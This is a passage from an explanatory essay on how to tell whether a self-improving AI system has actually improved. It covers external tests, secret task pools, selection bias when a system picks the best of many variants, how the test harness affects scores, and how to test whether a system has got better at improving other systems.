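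More seriously, the conjecture takes V for granted. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a program of their type can eventually turn itself into any other program, including all the worse ones. They also show that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, and they don't claim that a system past the threshold would reliably get better, so such a system would still face the circular test. Evolution increased intelligence without self-simulation, so the threshold, if there is one, applies only to systems that direct their own changes.

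### Tests from outside

The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to test the system against something outside it, often the world itself. To find out whether a new version forecasts the weather better than the old one, somebody can record both versions' forecasts for the next 300 days and compare them with the actual weather. We still have to trust our senses to read the thermometer, but that is true of everyone who measures anything, so it is no reason to doubt the machine in particular.

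Weather forecasting is only one task, though, and general intelligence covers any number of them. No finite set of tasks can measure it fully, because a program could store the answers to any list of tasks and be unable to do anything else. It helps to keep the questions secret. If examiners draw 100 tasks at random from a large pool and a system solves 90, it can probably solve between 84% and 96% of the pool. But nobody has a pool of all possible tasks, and people disagree about which tasks should count for more. A higher score may reflect improvement only on the kind of task in the pool, as with pupils who improve mainly on what they were taught.

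A system that selects its own successors can also mistake luck for improvement. Suppose it makes 100 variants of itself that are no better than the original, each able to solve half of the tasks in some pool. It tests each variant on 50 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. By chance alone, the winner will typically score about 68%, but on 50 fresh tasks it would probably solve only about half. This overestimate grows with the number of variants tried, so the system needs separate tasks to test whether the successor it chose is better.

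A model's score can depend as much on how a test is set up as on its tasks. Suppose a model plays 100 unfamiliar video games and has to work out the rules of each one. It plays through a harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It wins 60 games with a harness that shows it only the last few moves, and 95 with one that also lets it keep notes on what it has tried.

Both scores are valid. Examiners should give every model the same harness when comparing this model with others, but the second score shows what it can do with better tools. If a system rewrote its own harness and went from 60 wins to 95, people would disagree about whether it had become more intelligent, just as Chiang and Vinding disagree about whether a tool can be part of someone's intelligence.

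Examiners would need a different test to find out whether a system has become better at improving systems. They could give the old and new versions the same weak program, the same computers and a month each to improve it, then compare the improved programs on tasks that neither version had seen. The olympiad-marking experiment with hyperagents was a small test of this kind, though it covered only one step, from the original improver to the practised ones.
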